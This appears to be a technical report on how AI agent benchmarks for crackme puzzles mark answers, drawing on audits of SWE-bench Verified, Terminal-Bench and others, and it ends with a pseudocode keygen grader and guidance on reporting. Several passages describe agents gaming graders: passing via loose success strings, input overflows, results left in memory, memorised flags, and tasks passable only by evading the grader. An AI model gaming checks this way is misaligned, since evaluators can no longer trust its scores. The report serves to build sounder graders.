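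*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with a stored input and output. In the input-prediction task, the grader runs the function on the model's answer and passes the answer if the function returns the stored output. One function removes all trailing a's from a string, then all trailing e's. The stored input is xxxxaaee, which gives xxxxaa. GPT-4 answered xxxxaae, which passed because it gives the same output, but a grader that accepted only the stored input would have rejected it. Infinitely many inputs work, since xxxxaa can be followed by one or more e's and then any number of a's.

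GPT-4 solved 67% of the input-prediction tasks without writing out its reasoning. The paper doesn't report how many of GPT-4's correct answers matched the stored inputs, and there seems to be no published comparison of exact matching with execution on such tasks. Anyone with the logged answers could easily make that comparison, which would show how often correct answers match the stored input on a task very similar to a crackme.

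Later work also checked a proposed input by running the program on it. *CodeI/O* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict both the inputs and outputs of code, and checked predicted inputs this way. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes programs, runs them to get their outputs, and is then trained to work back from an output to an input. *TREAT* (2025) checks proposed inputs by running Python and Java functions on them.

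In *The Token Games* (2026), one model writes a puzzle function and another has to find an input that makes it return True. The first model must supply a working sample solution, but the second may submit any input that works.

CRUXEval is now too easy for agents. In a pilot run for *Codoku* (2026), an agent using GLM 5.2 solved all 1,600 of CRUXEval's input and output tasks, each within five minutes. Agents can run the functions, so the benchmark is now useful mainly for testing models without tools. A high solve rate on CRUXEval doesn't imply a high one on crackmes, where the agent gets machine code and has to work out the check first. But both have the same grading problem, because a function can map many inputs to one result.

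### When researchers rely on a unique answer

Marking answers by exact match to an answer key is sound if the task has only one correct answer. In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) chose four lossless compression algorithms for this reason. Decompressing losslessly compressed data returns the original exactly, so two different texts can't compress to the same data. If a model is given the compressor and its output and asked for the original text, there is therefore only one correct answer.

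The guarantee doesn't hold in the other direction. In another of their tasks, the model gets the decompressor and a text and has to find the compressed data. Run-length encoding, one of the four algorithms, stores a text as characters with counts, so aaa becomes (a, 3). A typical decompressor would also turn (a, 1), (a, 2) into aaa, but the answer key contains only the compressor's version. Models probably seldom give such an odd answer, so the effect on scores may be small.

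Their comparison can also accept wrong answers. Arithmetic coding, another of the algorithms, represents a whole text as one number between 0 and 1, along with a table of character counts. The grader treats two such numbers as equal if they differ by no more than about 0.001, but for most texts, changing the number by much less than that produces a different text. Running the decompressor on the model's answer would avoid both problems.

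### What accepting any answer can hide

Accepting every working input is a drawback if the aim is to test whether a model understands the whole program. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) added misleading comments to functions from CRUXEval and a second benchmark and tested 17 models. When the models had to predict outputs without step-by-step reasoning, the comments lowered their scores by an average of 24% of the original value. On CRUXEval's input-prediction tasks, the same kind of comments raised scores by 4%.

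Lam and colleagues explain that a model can ignore some branches of a function and still find an input that works, because several inputs are valid. Misleading comments sometimes pointed to such a shortcut, and the models then gave correct answers without understanding the rest of the code.

This objection matters less for crackmes, where any accepted input solves the puzzle, however easy the route to it. An author who wants to test a harder route should block the easy one. Marking against a stored answer that only the harder route produces would also fail people who understood the whole puzzle but chose another accepted input.

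### Checkers in programming contests

In a programming contest, entrants submit a program, and a judging system runs it on test inputs. Many problems allow several correct outputs for the same input. For example, a problem might ask for an order in which to do a list of tasks, with each task coming after those it depends on. If ten tasks have no dependencies, all 3,628,800 orders are correct. Organisers therefore write a checker, a program that reads the input and the entrant's output and decides whether the output is valid.

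*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, have several valid outputs. This doesn't give a rate for crackmes, because contest authors usually allow several outputs on purpose and say so in the problem, whereas the author of a crackme may not know that a second input works.

CodeContests, a widely used collection of 13,610 contest problems, came without checkers for problems with several valid outputs. Wang and colleagues removed unsuitable problems, replaced the tests, and had a language model write the missing checkers. They then ran 1.72 million real submissions, whose correct verdicts they knew, against the old and new tests for 10,166 problems.

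The old tests rejected at least 90% of correct submissions on more than 4,000 problems. The largest set of new tests accepted at least 90% of correct submissions and rejected at least 90% of wrong ones on almost twice as many problems as the old tests did. The missing checkers account for only part of this large improvement. Many of the old test inputs were also invalid, for example because they broke a limit stated in the problem, and about a third of the old inputs failed the new validation programs. Wang and colleagues fixed both faults together, so their results don't isolate the effect of the checkers.

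A rough calculation suggests that the missing checkers can't explain all the failures. If a quarter of the 10,166 problems have several valid outputs, that is about 2,500 problems. Even if those problems all rejected nearly every correct submission, about 1,500 of the 4,000 failures would need another explanation. The collection also includes problems from other sites, so the true share may differ from a quarter.

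Grading against a single stored answer rejects a larger share of correct solutions in programming contests than in crackmes. Without a checker that accepts other valid outputs, a contest program must match the stored output on every test, and CodeContests averages 101 tests per problem. If a correct program has an independent 95% chance of matching on each test, it has only about a 0.6% chance of passing all 101. A crackme password is compared once, so a 95% match rate means that 5% of correct answers are rejected. Keygens are closer to the contest case if the grader compares their serials with stored ones for several usernames, since one mismatch is enough to fail.

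Checkers can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues found that their language model made most of its errors on problems with several solutions, and that the faulty checkers rejected correct answers more often than they accepted wrong ones. They tested each checker on the sample output from the problem statement, but this test misses a checker that accepts the sample and rejects every other solution.

*AutoCode* (2025) describes a broader test of checkers. A language model writes three candidate checkers and 40 test cases with expected verdicts, including outputs that look reasonable but may be wrong. The system keeps the candidate that does best on these cases, whereas a crackme already contains its own checker.

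### False rejections in mathematics

Graders for mathematics problems usually compare the model's final answer with a stored one, using rules that recognise some equivalent forms. In *TinyV*, their study of mathematics training, Xu and colleagues also measured how often such a grader rejects correct answers. They generated four answers to each of over 250,000 problems with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, then marked them with Prime Verifier, a common rule-based grader.

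The grader rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other language models then re-marked these, and Xu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if both agreed. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual check of 200 of them found one mistake.

The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all answers. The score formula instead uses the false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that the grader rejects. A rough estimate of that rate starts with one million answers, four for each of 250,000 problems. Subtracting the 226,000 rejected answers leaves at most 774,000 that the grader accepted. If all 774,000 were correct, the grader rejected 87,000 of 861,000 correct answers, or about 10%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because some of the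 774,000 were in the wrong format and weren't accepted.

In most of these rejections, the model seems to have given the same answer as the answer key but written it differently. Xu and colleagues sorted the causes into seven groups. Differences in wording were the most common, followed by formatting and notation. In one case, the key has the interval (−∞, −5) and the model wrote k < −5. In others, the model listed the same solutions in a different order.

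Some of their examples are debatable. They count 1.3% as correct where the answer key has 1.27%, and 85.71 where it has 600/7. A stricter marker would reject both, so the measured rate depends partly on how much rounding the marker allows. The two re-marking models also found three questions whose stored answers were wrong.

The 10% estimate is therefore most relevant to crackmes where one answer can be written in several ways, such as the hexadecimal strings in CREBench. A better rule for comparing notation would recover many of the lost mathematics answers, but it wouldn't help with string-inspector, whose accepted answers are different numbers.

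### Audits of agent benchmarks

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, distinguish two kinds of validity that a benchmark can lack. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the skill the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent has completed the task. A crackme can be a good test of reverse engineering and still lack outcome validity if its answer key rejects inputs that the program accepts.

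The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has items for both kinds of validity. A grader that compares strings should allow for equivalent expressions. A grader that compares a system's final state with stored states should have every state that a successful agent could produce. The same principle would require a crackme's answer key to list every input the program accepts.

Zhu and colleagues also treat an answer that ignores a stated format as a real failure, so a grader may fairly reject uppercase hexadecimal if the instructions ask for lowercase.

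They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven and in task validity in seven. These counts aren't rates of false rejection, and many of the examples they measured inflate scores. For instance, an agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, because some of those tasks are impossible and the grader expects no change. Faulty string matching in WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, raised scores by 5.2%.

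#### Wrong reference answers in tool-use tasks

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks that require online tools and databases. Its grader checks whether the agent produced the required effects, such as a change to a file or a value returned by a tool, and ignores the agent's final answer.

To test this approach, annotators reviewed all 750 results from one model. They judged 99% of the questions valid but only 79% of the reference answers fully correct. A grader that compared final answers with these references could therefore penalise correct work on about one task in five. The annotators' agreement on whether the reference answers were correct was only moderate, at 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the 79% figure is uncertain.

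Kamiński and colleagues point out that a stored answer soon goes out of date if it depends on live data such as a current price. This is mainly evidence about faulty answer keys, not about tasks with several correct answers. A crackme's check normally stays the same, so its answer key can't go out of date in this way.

Checking effects also produced false rejections. The annotators agreed with about 95% of the passes the grader reported but only 74% of its results overall, so they must have disagreed with more than 26% of the failures it reported. In those cases, they apparently thought the agent had done the task.

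One possible cause is that the benchmark replays recorded tool responses from a successful run to give every model the same conditions. An agent gets an error if it makes a call that isn't in the recording, so an agent that takes an entirely new route fails even if that route would have worked on the live system. Kamiński and colleagues accept this loss for repeatable scores. Crackme graders can usually avoid this trade-off because they can run the whole program on any input and get the same verdict every time.

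The study also estimates how faulty references affect scores. On 104 of the 750 tasks, the recorded reference run didn't fully satisfy the task's requirements. Removing these tasks raised every model's score by about six points and left the ranking unchanged. Broken tasks tend to lower all models' scores alike, but an answer key that lists only one correct answer can change the ranking.

#### Terminal-Bench tasks that no agent solved

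Terminal-Bench gives agents practical tasks on a computer's command line. In *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026) examined the production records of the benchmark's third version, which contain 639 scored tasks. For 125 of these tasks, no agent had passed in an ordinary attempt, meaning one without instructions to cheat. The researchers sorted these 125 tasks using runs of each task author's reference solution, other test runs and logs.

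| What the records show | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution passes, and no other fault appears | 78 |
| The reference solution fails | 14 |
| Technical failures ended at least half of the ordinary attempts | 8 |
| The task can be passed only by getting around the grader | 4 |
| Too little evidence to tell | 21 |

A score of zero was therefore misleading or unexplained for 47 of the 125 tasks. The 14 failed reference solutions are the clearest sign of an error, although the error may be in the solution, the grader or the task's setup.

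None of the rows counts correct solutions that the grader rejected for differing from the reference solution. A task with this fault would be among the 78, because its reference solution passes. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues acknowledge that one passing reference solution doesn't show that every valid solution would pass. The records contain only one run of the reference solution for 53 of the 78 tasks, but more runs of the same solution wouldn't reveal the fault.

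string-inspector would pass this kind of audit, because its fault appears only when someone submits an accepted number other than the stored flag.

#### SWE-bench Verified and the names of functions

The clearest evidence about tasks with several correct answers comes from software repair. In SWE-bench, an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project, and the grader runs tests on the changed code. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the original tests were often too specific and could reject correct solutions. OpenAI released the Verified version in August 2024 to remove such faults.

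In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that reject working solutions. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) puts the number of audited problems at 138, so about 82 had this fault.

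Whale Alert's summary also separates two causes. In 35.5% of the audited problems, or about 49, the tests accepted only the function names that the original programmer had chosen, although the problem description didn't give them and many others would work equally well. This is very close to a crackme whose answer key accepts only the author's input. In another 18.8%, or about 26, the grader was plainly in error because the tests checked for unrelated features, so an agent could fail after doing everything the description asked.

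The 138 problems are 27.6% of the benchmark's 500. The 49 with unstated names are about 10% of the benchmark, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI audited only problems that models often failed. The 10% figure doesn't transfer directly to crackmes, because repairing software involves many more free choices than finding a short password.

A strict test can also favour agents that remember the original solution. Whale Alert reports that the audit found models reproducing exact fixes, a sign that the fixes had been in their training data. An agent that remembers the original function name passes a test that an agent solving the problem independently may fail. In string-inspector, an agent that has read a walkthrough might pass by submitting the intended flag from memory, while an agent that works out the arithmetic could submit another valid number and receive no credit.

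OpenAI's 59.4% is high partly because the audit looked only at problems that models often failed. False rejections make up a larger share of recorded failures as agents improve. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. If an agent solves 500 of 1,000 tasks, the grader rejects 25 correct answers, so about 5% of the agent's 525 recorded failures are false rejections. If a better agent solves 950, the grader rejects about 48 correct answers, so nearly half of that agent's 98 recorded failures are false rejections.

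## Designing a check that accepts every correct answer and refuses wrong ones

A puzzle's author has to decide what the agent should deliver before deciding how to mark answers. This could be any input the program accepts, the author's own secret, or the algorithm behind the check. The toy program accepts both 45 and 54, but 54 is not the author's secret. Submitting 54 is also poor evidence that the agent understood the algorithm, since a script could find it by trying all hundred two-digit strings.

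*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define precisely what they want to measure before they develop or run a test. Crackme authors can easily skip this step, because the usual instructions don't specify what the puzzle measures. "Find the password" suggests there is only one, while "find a password that works" allows several.

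### What the agent has to deliver

For most crackmes, the natural goal is to find any input the program accepts. The program defines success, so the agent can test its answer before submitting it, and the grader can repeat the test. But an agent can sometimes find an accepted input without understanding much of the program. rCTF advises contest authors against programs that compare a flag one character at a time and stop at the first mistake. A solver can recover the flag from left to right by counting the instructions such a program executes for each guess. A 20-character password with 95 possible characters in each position then takes at most 1,900 guesses. An author who dislikes this shortcut should remove it from the program, since a solver who uses it has still followed the instructions.

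If the goal is to recover the algorithm, the agent has to submit something that demonstrates a general solution. For puzzles with usernames, this can be a keygen. ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, applies the same idea to whole programs. The agent can run a program but not read it, and has to write a new one that behaves the same way. According to *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised version by Vetto, a company that builds such tasks, an agent solves a task only if its program passes every behavioural test.

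For a crackme with a single password, the author could ask for a function that predicts whether the program accepts a given string, then test it on hidden strings. The author has to choose those strings carefully. The contest puzzle string-inspector accepts only twelve of the 10¹³ possible 13-digit numbers, so a function that always answers "rejected" would be right on almost every random string. The hidden strings therefore have to include accepted inputs, along with rejected ones that break only one condition.

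Another option is to judge the agent's reasoning. Benkraouda and colleagues score a run on eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the flag. They use fixed rules to confirm stages that leave a trace, such as building a solver script. For four stages that require understanding, including naming the algorithm and stating the conditions on a valid input, they use a language model as judge. The judge is given a short description of the solution, but not the flag or whether the run succeeded. This method can credit an agent that understood the check but failed to finish, but the judge can make mistakes. It suits diagnosis better than deciding whether a submitted string is correct.

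### When a single key is right

A check should accept only one answer when something outside the program requires one exact value. Silent Signer, a puzzle listed in pwn.college's *THCon 2K26 CTF*, describes its program as part of a factory's firmware-signing system, and the solver must find the signing token that the program accepts. If other machines in such a system also checked the token, a string that satisfied only this program would be useless to an investigator. The puzzle's author could then fairly accept only the real token.

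A check should require one specific value only if the program contains enough information to identify it. The login program with the 16-bit hash accepts about 6 × 10²⁴ passwords, and nothing in it shows which one its author chose, so marking answers against the original password would reward luck. A program that stores a SHA-256 hash of the password avoids this problem, because no solver can find a second match.

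A contest may also need a single string because its scoreboard compares strings. That comparison works if the author has shown that only one input passes, or if the program gives every successful player the same flag. rCTF tells authors not to plant fake flags, because players should get credit for anything they find that resembles a real one. A second input that the program accepts has a stronger claim to credit than a fake flag does.

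### Five ways to handle several correct answers

An author can change the puzzle until only the reference solution passes, then use a constraint solver to prove that no other input does. This takes the author some time, and the solver may fail if the program is too complex. The proof covers only the input lengths and characters that the author included in the query.

Adding a SHA-256 comparison, as in RedVelvet, makes the answer unique in practice but can force players to guess. If the other conditions allow 1.54 million strings, a solver can hash them all within seconds. If they allow 5 × 10²³, as in the crackme half-twins, a machine that hashes a billion strings per second would need more than 15 million years. Puzzle authors should therefore add conditions that a solver can work backwards from, and use a hash only when the remaining candidates are few enough to try.

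Stating an extra rule in the task text, such as the two leading zeros in string-inspector, takes much less work. But the rule can still allow several answers without the author noticing. If a program compares a 32-bit checksum and the instructions ask for eight lowercase letters, around 49 of the about 209 billion candidates will pass by chance, besides the reference solution. The program should also enforce the rule, or it will print "Correct" for strings that the grader refuses. rCTF recommends enforcing any property of the flag that the solution relies on, such as a known prefix or a fixed length.

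The author can instead store a list of every solution as the key. In *Deal or No Deal*, a player drew a contest program's checks as a graph and searched it for paths of 25 characters. The player expected one path but found 26, and the program accepted every alternative the player tried. A key can easily hold 26 strings, but the list might be incomplete. That graph contains loops, so longer strings might also pass unless the program requires 25 characters. The author should take the list from a search that has ruled out any further solution, and run the program on every entry.

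Running the original program on each submission avoids the need for a list of correct answers. The main difficulty is providing a safe environment in which each program works, with the right processor, operating system and libraries. Rewriting the check in a more convenient language adds a new source of error. CTFtime's *RUN!*, a write-up on a site that collects contest solutions, describes a Windows program that adds up the character codes of the username and uses the total to seed C's random-number generator. The serial selects numbers from the resulting sequence. As 00xc explains in another write-up, the selected numbers must add up to 773,558 modulo 13,371,337.

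The order of the selected numbers doesn't affect their sum, so rearranging the two-character blocks of a valid serial gives another valid one. A grader that runs the Windows program accepts both. But the C standard doesn't specify how the random-number generator works, and Windows and Linux typically produce different sequences from the same seed, so a grader that copied the check exactly but ran it on Linux would reject serials that the original accepts.

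Finally, the program can release a secret when it receives an accepted input, as Sora's server did. The agent submits that secret, and the grader needs to store only one string. This arrangement is common in contests and on teaching sites:

- In NYU OSIRIS Lab's *nix philosophies*, the character codes of the input must add up to 1,603. A short script can generate many such strings, and the program loads the flag from a file when the player succeeds.
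- A player called mideno passed a product-key check with a key made of As, a J and four Zs, and sent it to the contest's server to finish the challenge.
- An exercise in pwn.college's *Binary Exploitation and Reverse Engineering* gives the flag to anyone who builds a file that passes the program's check.

For agents, the secret should be random and new for each run. Benkraouda and colleagues found that models could reproduce picoCTF flags after reading only the challenge descriptions. A new secret prevents this, but a model might still remember an accepted input from a published walkthrough, so the task author also has to change the constants in the program. METR's *Desiderata*, guidance for task authors from an organisation that evaluates AI agents, recommends a randomly generated 10-character string over a yes-or-no answer, which an agent could guess. There are about 8 × 10¹⁷ such strings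 if they can contain digits and both upper- and lower-case letters.

The agent must not have access to the secret until the check succeeds, so the secret can't be in the copy of the program that the agent analyses. Each puzzle therefore needs a small server that the agent can connect to. The server should also record when it releases the secret. Otherwise, an agent that solves the puzzle but copies the secret wrongly looks the same in the results as one that never solved it.

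| Design | Main cost | Correct answers lost if | Wrong answers pass if | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the answer unique | author's time and a solver proof | the proof missed an accepted input | the stored answer is wrong | new puzzles |
| State an extra rule | one sentence | several answers still fit the rule | the stored answer is wrong | puzzles with a few known alternatives |
| List all solutions | a complete search | the list has gaps | the list contains an untested string | small solution sets |
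| Run the original program | a suitable sandbox | the environment or input bytes differ | the success signal is too loose | agent benchmarks |
| Release a random secret | a server for each puzzle | the connection cuts off the input | the secret leaks | contests with a scoreboard |

The first three designs work only if the author knows the whole solution set, and the write-ups of string-inspector and *Deal or No Deal* suggest that authors often don't. Running the program or releasing a secret works even if the author wrongly believes there is only one answer. For an agent benchmark, running the original program is usually better because it doesn't need a network connection. An author can also make the answer unique, which gives the grader a second, independent check.

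### When the program appears to accept a wrong answer

Running the program removes most false rejections, but it creates new ways to accept wrong answers. A common cause is a badly chosen success signal. A case-insensitive search of the output for "correct" also matches "Incorrect". If the program repeats the input in its error message, an agent can make it print "Correct" by submitting that word. Some programs print encouraging messages, such as "Stage 1 passed", before the last check.

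Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of a similar mistake in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. One of its attacks makes a database pause by sending it a SLEEP command. The grader looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log, but the word appeared there even when the database had not executed the command. The mistake raised agents' measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

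The exit status, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it ends, is often more reliable than text. By convention, zero means the program finished without an error. But a simple crackme may return zero whether it prints "Correct" or "Wrong", so the author has to test what each program does. The safest rule requires the exact final line and, where it distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, the exit status too. Some programs have more than one kind of success, like the puzzle in which Marechal found both a "success" and an "epic success", so their instructions have to specify which one counts.

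#### Time and environment

Some programs accept an input at one time or on one machine but reject it at another time or on another machine. If a password contains the current hour, an agent can find it at 14:59 and fail when the grader runs at 15:00. The grader should set its clock to the time of the submission, or the puzzle's author should remove the dependence. The crackmes.one submission rules require authors to test on a clean system and forbid checks based on hardware identifiers such as a network card's address.

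Protection against debuggers can also interfere with grading. Silent Signer rejects every token while a debugger is attached, and it needs administrator rights to run. A grader that traced the program or ran it as an ordinary user could reject the right token. One of CrackMeBench's generated programs has a timing check that detects the delays a debugger causes. An overloaded machine could cause similar delays, so the program might reject a correct password.

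Environments also change. Zhu and colleagues found that updates to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in one part of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, and lowered a leading agent's score there by 28 points. A crackme is easier to protect because it can run without the internet. The author should store the libraries and system image along with the program, and run the reference solution before each round of marking. If the reference solution fails, something in the environment has changed.

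#### Inputs that succeed through a bug

Suppose a program has room for a 16-character password and stores the result of its password check in the next byte of memory, where zero means failure. If the program doesn't limit the input's length, a seventeenth character may overwrite the result and make the program print "Correct". This input counts as accepted because the unmodified program reports success, but the puzzle's author never meant it to work.

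An input that exploits the bug should count if the instructions ask for any accepted input. An author who wants to exclude such inputs can best do so before release, by fixing the bug or by stating a 16-character limit that the grader enforces. Adding the limit after agents have exploited the bug would turn correct answers into wrong ones. The evaluator can still report these solutions separately, since they show a different skill from working out the check.

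#### How to run the program safely

The grader should run an unmodified copy of the program outside the agent's workspace, as David and Gervais do in CrackMeBench. Recording the file's SHA-256 hash lets the evaluator confirm that the copy hasn't changed.

Each check needs a fresh, isolated process. Some programs save a "registered" file after a successful login and skip the password check the next time. If the grader reused the same folder, the first correct answer would make every later answer pass. Zhu and colleagues report that KernelBench, a benchmark for graphics-processor code, left correct results in memory where the agents' programs could read them.

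The program must receive exactly the bytes that the agent submitted. One accepted key for Sora is `75<"72"%5($."0(G`, which contains quotation marks, brackets and a dollar sign. If the grader inserted this key into a shell command, the shell would try to interpret those characters, so the grader should pass the string directly to the program. Bytes outside the ASCII range need a safe format such as hexadecimal, because storing byte 194 as ordinary UTF-8 text, for example, turns it into two bytes.

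METR advises graders to tolerate small formatting errors, such as single quotation marks in JSON. For a crackme, the grader should tolerate errors in the wrapper around the answer but not in the answer itself, where a space or newline can change whether the program accepts it. If stray newlines are common, the grader can try the exact string first and then try it without the final newline. The program still checks both versions, so this doesn't let a wrong password through.

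A long input to a network server can arrive in pieces. rCTF warns that a program that reads only once may start checking before the rest arrives and reject a correct answer on a slow connection. The instructions for RUN!, quoted in CTFtime's *Securinet RUN! Write Up*, mention possible buffering issues with the contest's server but say these won't affect the challenge. The server should keep reading until it has received the whole input.

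The last precaution is to define the success signal before the evaluation starts and to record the program's full output so that someone can check the verdict later.

### How many usernames to test

Testing a few hidden usernames is enough to catch a memorised serial, but a keygen that fails for only some names is harder to catch. If a keygen works for a fraction p of all usernames and the grader draws n of them at random, the keygen passes all n checks with probability pⁿ.

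| Share of usernames the script gets right | Passes 1 check | Passes 10 checks | Passes 30 checks | Passes 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | practically never | practically never |
| 90% | 90% | 35% | 4% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

Ten checks are too few to reliably catch a script that fails for one username in ten. Thirty checks catch it 96% of the time. For a 95% chance of catching a script that fails for one username in a hundred, the grader needs 299 checks. This is usually practical because most crackmes run in a fraction of a second.

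Choosing some of the usernames deliberately works better than adding random ones, because a script's errors are seldom spread evenly. It may fail for names longer than eight characters or names with accented letters, and a random sample of short English names would miss both failures. The test set should include the shortest and longest names the instructions allow, and each permitted type of character.

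If an agent may submit three times, the grader should use the same usernames each time, so that resubmitting an unchanged script doesn't help. With 30 new random names per submission, a script that is right 90% of the time would have about a 12% chance of passing at least once.

More checks also give a correct keygen more chances to fail for unrelated reasons. If the sandbox fails in one check out of a thousand, and the grader counts each sandbox failure as a wrong answer, a correct keygen has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. The grader has to detect sandbox failures and repeat those checks.

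### A grader for a puzzle with many valid serials

A simplified version of RUN! shows how these rules work together. The program takes a username and a serial of exactly four digits. It adds up the username's character codes, divides the total by 97, and accepts any serial that leaves the same remainder when divided by 97. For the username "ada", the codes 97, 100 and 97 add up to 294, which leaves a remainder of 3. The 104 valid serials are 0003, 0100, 0197 and so on up to 9994.

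The agent has to submit a keygen. This pseudocode marks it:

```
PROGRAM = stored original; check its hash before marking
NAMES   = 30 hidden usernames, the same for every submission
KEY     = the author's own serial for each username (for the log only)

grade(script):
    all_passed = true
    for name in NAMES:
        out = run script with argument name
              in a new sandbox that does not contain PROGRAM
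        if the sandbox failed: repeat, up to 3 times, then return UNDECIDED
        if script crashed or took more than 10 seconds:
            log(name, out, "no serial"); all_passed = false; continue

        serial = out without one final newline
        if serial contains a zero byte or is longer than 1000 bytes:
            log(name, serial, "malformed"); all_passed = false; continue

        result = run a new copy of PROGRAM with arguments [name, serial]
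                 in another new sandbox, without a shell or network
        if the sandbox failed: repeat, up to 3 times, then return UNDECIDED

        accepted = result.finished_in_time
                   and result.exit_status == 0
                   and result.output == "Serial accepted" + newline
        log(name, serial, result, accepted, serial == KEY[name])
        if not accepted: all_passed = false

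    if all_passed: return CORRECT
    else: return WRONG
```

The script's sandbox doesn't contain the program because a script could otherwise try all 10,000 serials on it until one passed. That would be a valid way to find one serial, but it wouldn't show that the agent had recovered the rule. A script could still include a copy of the program, so the instructions should state whether this is allowed. They should also state the size limit, although no sensible serial for this puzzle comes near it.

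The grader needs to handle a serial containing a zero byte separately, because operating systems use that byte to mark the end of a command-line argument. Otherwise, such a serial could crash the grader. METR advises that an unusable answer should score zero without causing an error.

The grader continues after a failed check so that the log shows how many usernames the script handled correctly. A script that passes 29 of 30 gets the same mark as one that passes none, but the first probably has one small bug, while the second may have the wrong output format.

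The answer key never affects the mark, because a correct keygen can produce valid serials that differ from the author's. The username "ada" has 104 valid serials, so a correct keygen that picked one at random would match the author's choice less than 1% of the time. Across 30 usernames, it would practically never match them all.

### Testing the grader

A grader is software, so it needs its own tests. Vetto describes two requirements for the tests it uses to mark rebuilt programs: the original program must pass them, and a dummy program must fail them. Vetto also checks for tests whose results change from run to run, and leaves ambiguous cases to human reviewers. CrackMeBench's test suite confirms that the benchmark's oracles accept known valid answers and reject invalid ones.

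Both approaches could still miss the central problem here. If the only known valid answer is the reference solution, a grader that compares it with a stored key passes the test. The test set needs accepted inputs that the author didn't choose, preferably from a constraint solver. For the simplified puzzle, a useful set consists of these keygens:

| Test keygen | Serial for "ada" | Expected mark |
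|---|---|---|
| The author's, which adds 4074 to the remainder | 4077 | correct |
| Prints the lowest valid serial | 0003 | correct |
| Prints the highest valid serial | 9994 | correct |
| Omits leading zeros | 3 | wrong |
| Adds one to a valid serial | 4078 | wrong |
| Reads only the first eight characters of the username | 0003 | wrong |
| Follows a decoy function that divides by 89 | 0027 | wrong |
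| Prints 4077 for every username | 4077 | wrong |
| Prints nothing | (empty) | wrong |

The keygen that reads only the first eight characters shows why the choice of hidden usernames matters. It produces correct keys for "ada" and every other name of up to eight characters. It also produces a correct key for "alexandra", because the ninth letter, "a", has the code 97 and so doesn't change the remainder after division by 97. The name "alexandria" exposes the fault, because its last two letters add 202 to the total and change the remainder by 8.

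The decoy test guards against a grader built from a function that the program never runs, like the decoy in the Jormugandr puzzle. If the unused function divided by 89 instead of 97, the grader would accept 0027 and reject 0003.

For puzzles that ask for a password directly, the test set should contain the reference solution, several alternatives found by a solver, and near misses such as the reference solution with one character changed or an extra character at the end. If the program accepts passwords with quotation marks or spaces, at least one alternative should include them, to test whether the input arrives intact. The set should also include the empty string, because a faulty comparison loop can accept it.

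Each test should run many times in fresh sandboxes. If a verdict changes in one run out of twenty, 20 repeats have a 64% chance of revealing it, and 60 have a 95% chance. When a verdict changes, it is better to find and fix what differs between the runs, or to leave the puzzle out, than to take the majority verdict, which would hide the cause.

### Comparing the key with the program

If a benchmark already has an answer key, its maintainers should keep it and log whether each submission matches. This takes almost no extra work and shows how often a correct answer differs from the author's, a figure missing from the published reverse-engineering benchmarks. If the program accepts 200 answers and 30 don't match the key, the match rate is 85%, and marking by the key alone would have rejected those 30 correct answers.

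A person should examine each case where the program and the key disagree. If the program accepts an answer that isn't in the key, the answer may be another correct one, or the success signal may be faulty. The reviewer can usually tell which by running the program by hand and reading the code that leads to the success message. If the program rejects an answer that is in the key, the cause is probably the environment, the input bytes or an error in the key. This case is more urgent because the same fault may be rejecting other correct answers.

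Keygen puzzles need a different routine, since nearly every correct serial may differ from the stored one and reviewing 30 mismatches for each submission would waste time. One review per puzzle is enough to confirm that it has several valid serials. The reviewer can then focus on unusual cases, such as a script that passes with serials in an unexpected format.

The reviewer should also read some submissions that failed both the comparison with the key and the program's own check. A stray newline can make a correct answer fail both. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and reading the records of failed runs. If a reviewer checks 100 randomly chosen rejections and finds no mistakes, probably fewer than 3% of all rejections are mistaken.

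When a reviewer finds a fault in the grader, the evaluator should fix it and re-mark every stored submission from all models. Otherwise, only the models whose results happened to attract attention will have their scores corrected. Re-marking can't fully repair runs in which the agent changed its approach after seeing a false rejection, so those runs may need repeating.

### What a benchmark report should disclose

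Readers can't judge a score without knowing how the benchmark marked the answers. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agent benchmarks and found no acknowledgement of design or implementation weaknesses in eight of them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 announcement from the US standards agency NIST, presents draft guidance with a section on analysing and reporting results.

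For reverse-engineering puzzles, a report should include:

- **The goal and instructions.** Whether the agent had to find any accepted input, the author's secret or the algorithm, and the exact text that it received.
- **The marking method for each puzzle.** Whether the grader used a key, a list, the original program or a released secret, and which success signal it required.
- **The search for other solutions.** Whether the author found one solution, found several or couldn't decide, with the input lengths and characters that the search covered.
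- **The environment.** The program's hash, the system image, the clock setting, the time limit and any special rights that the program needs.
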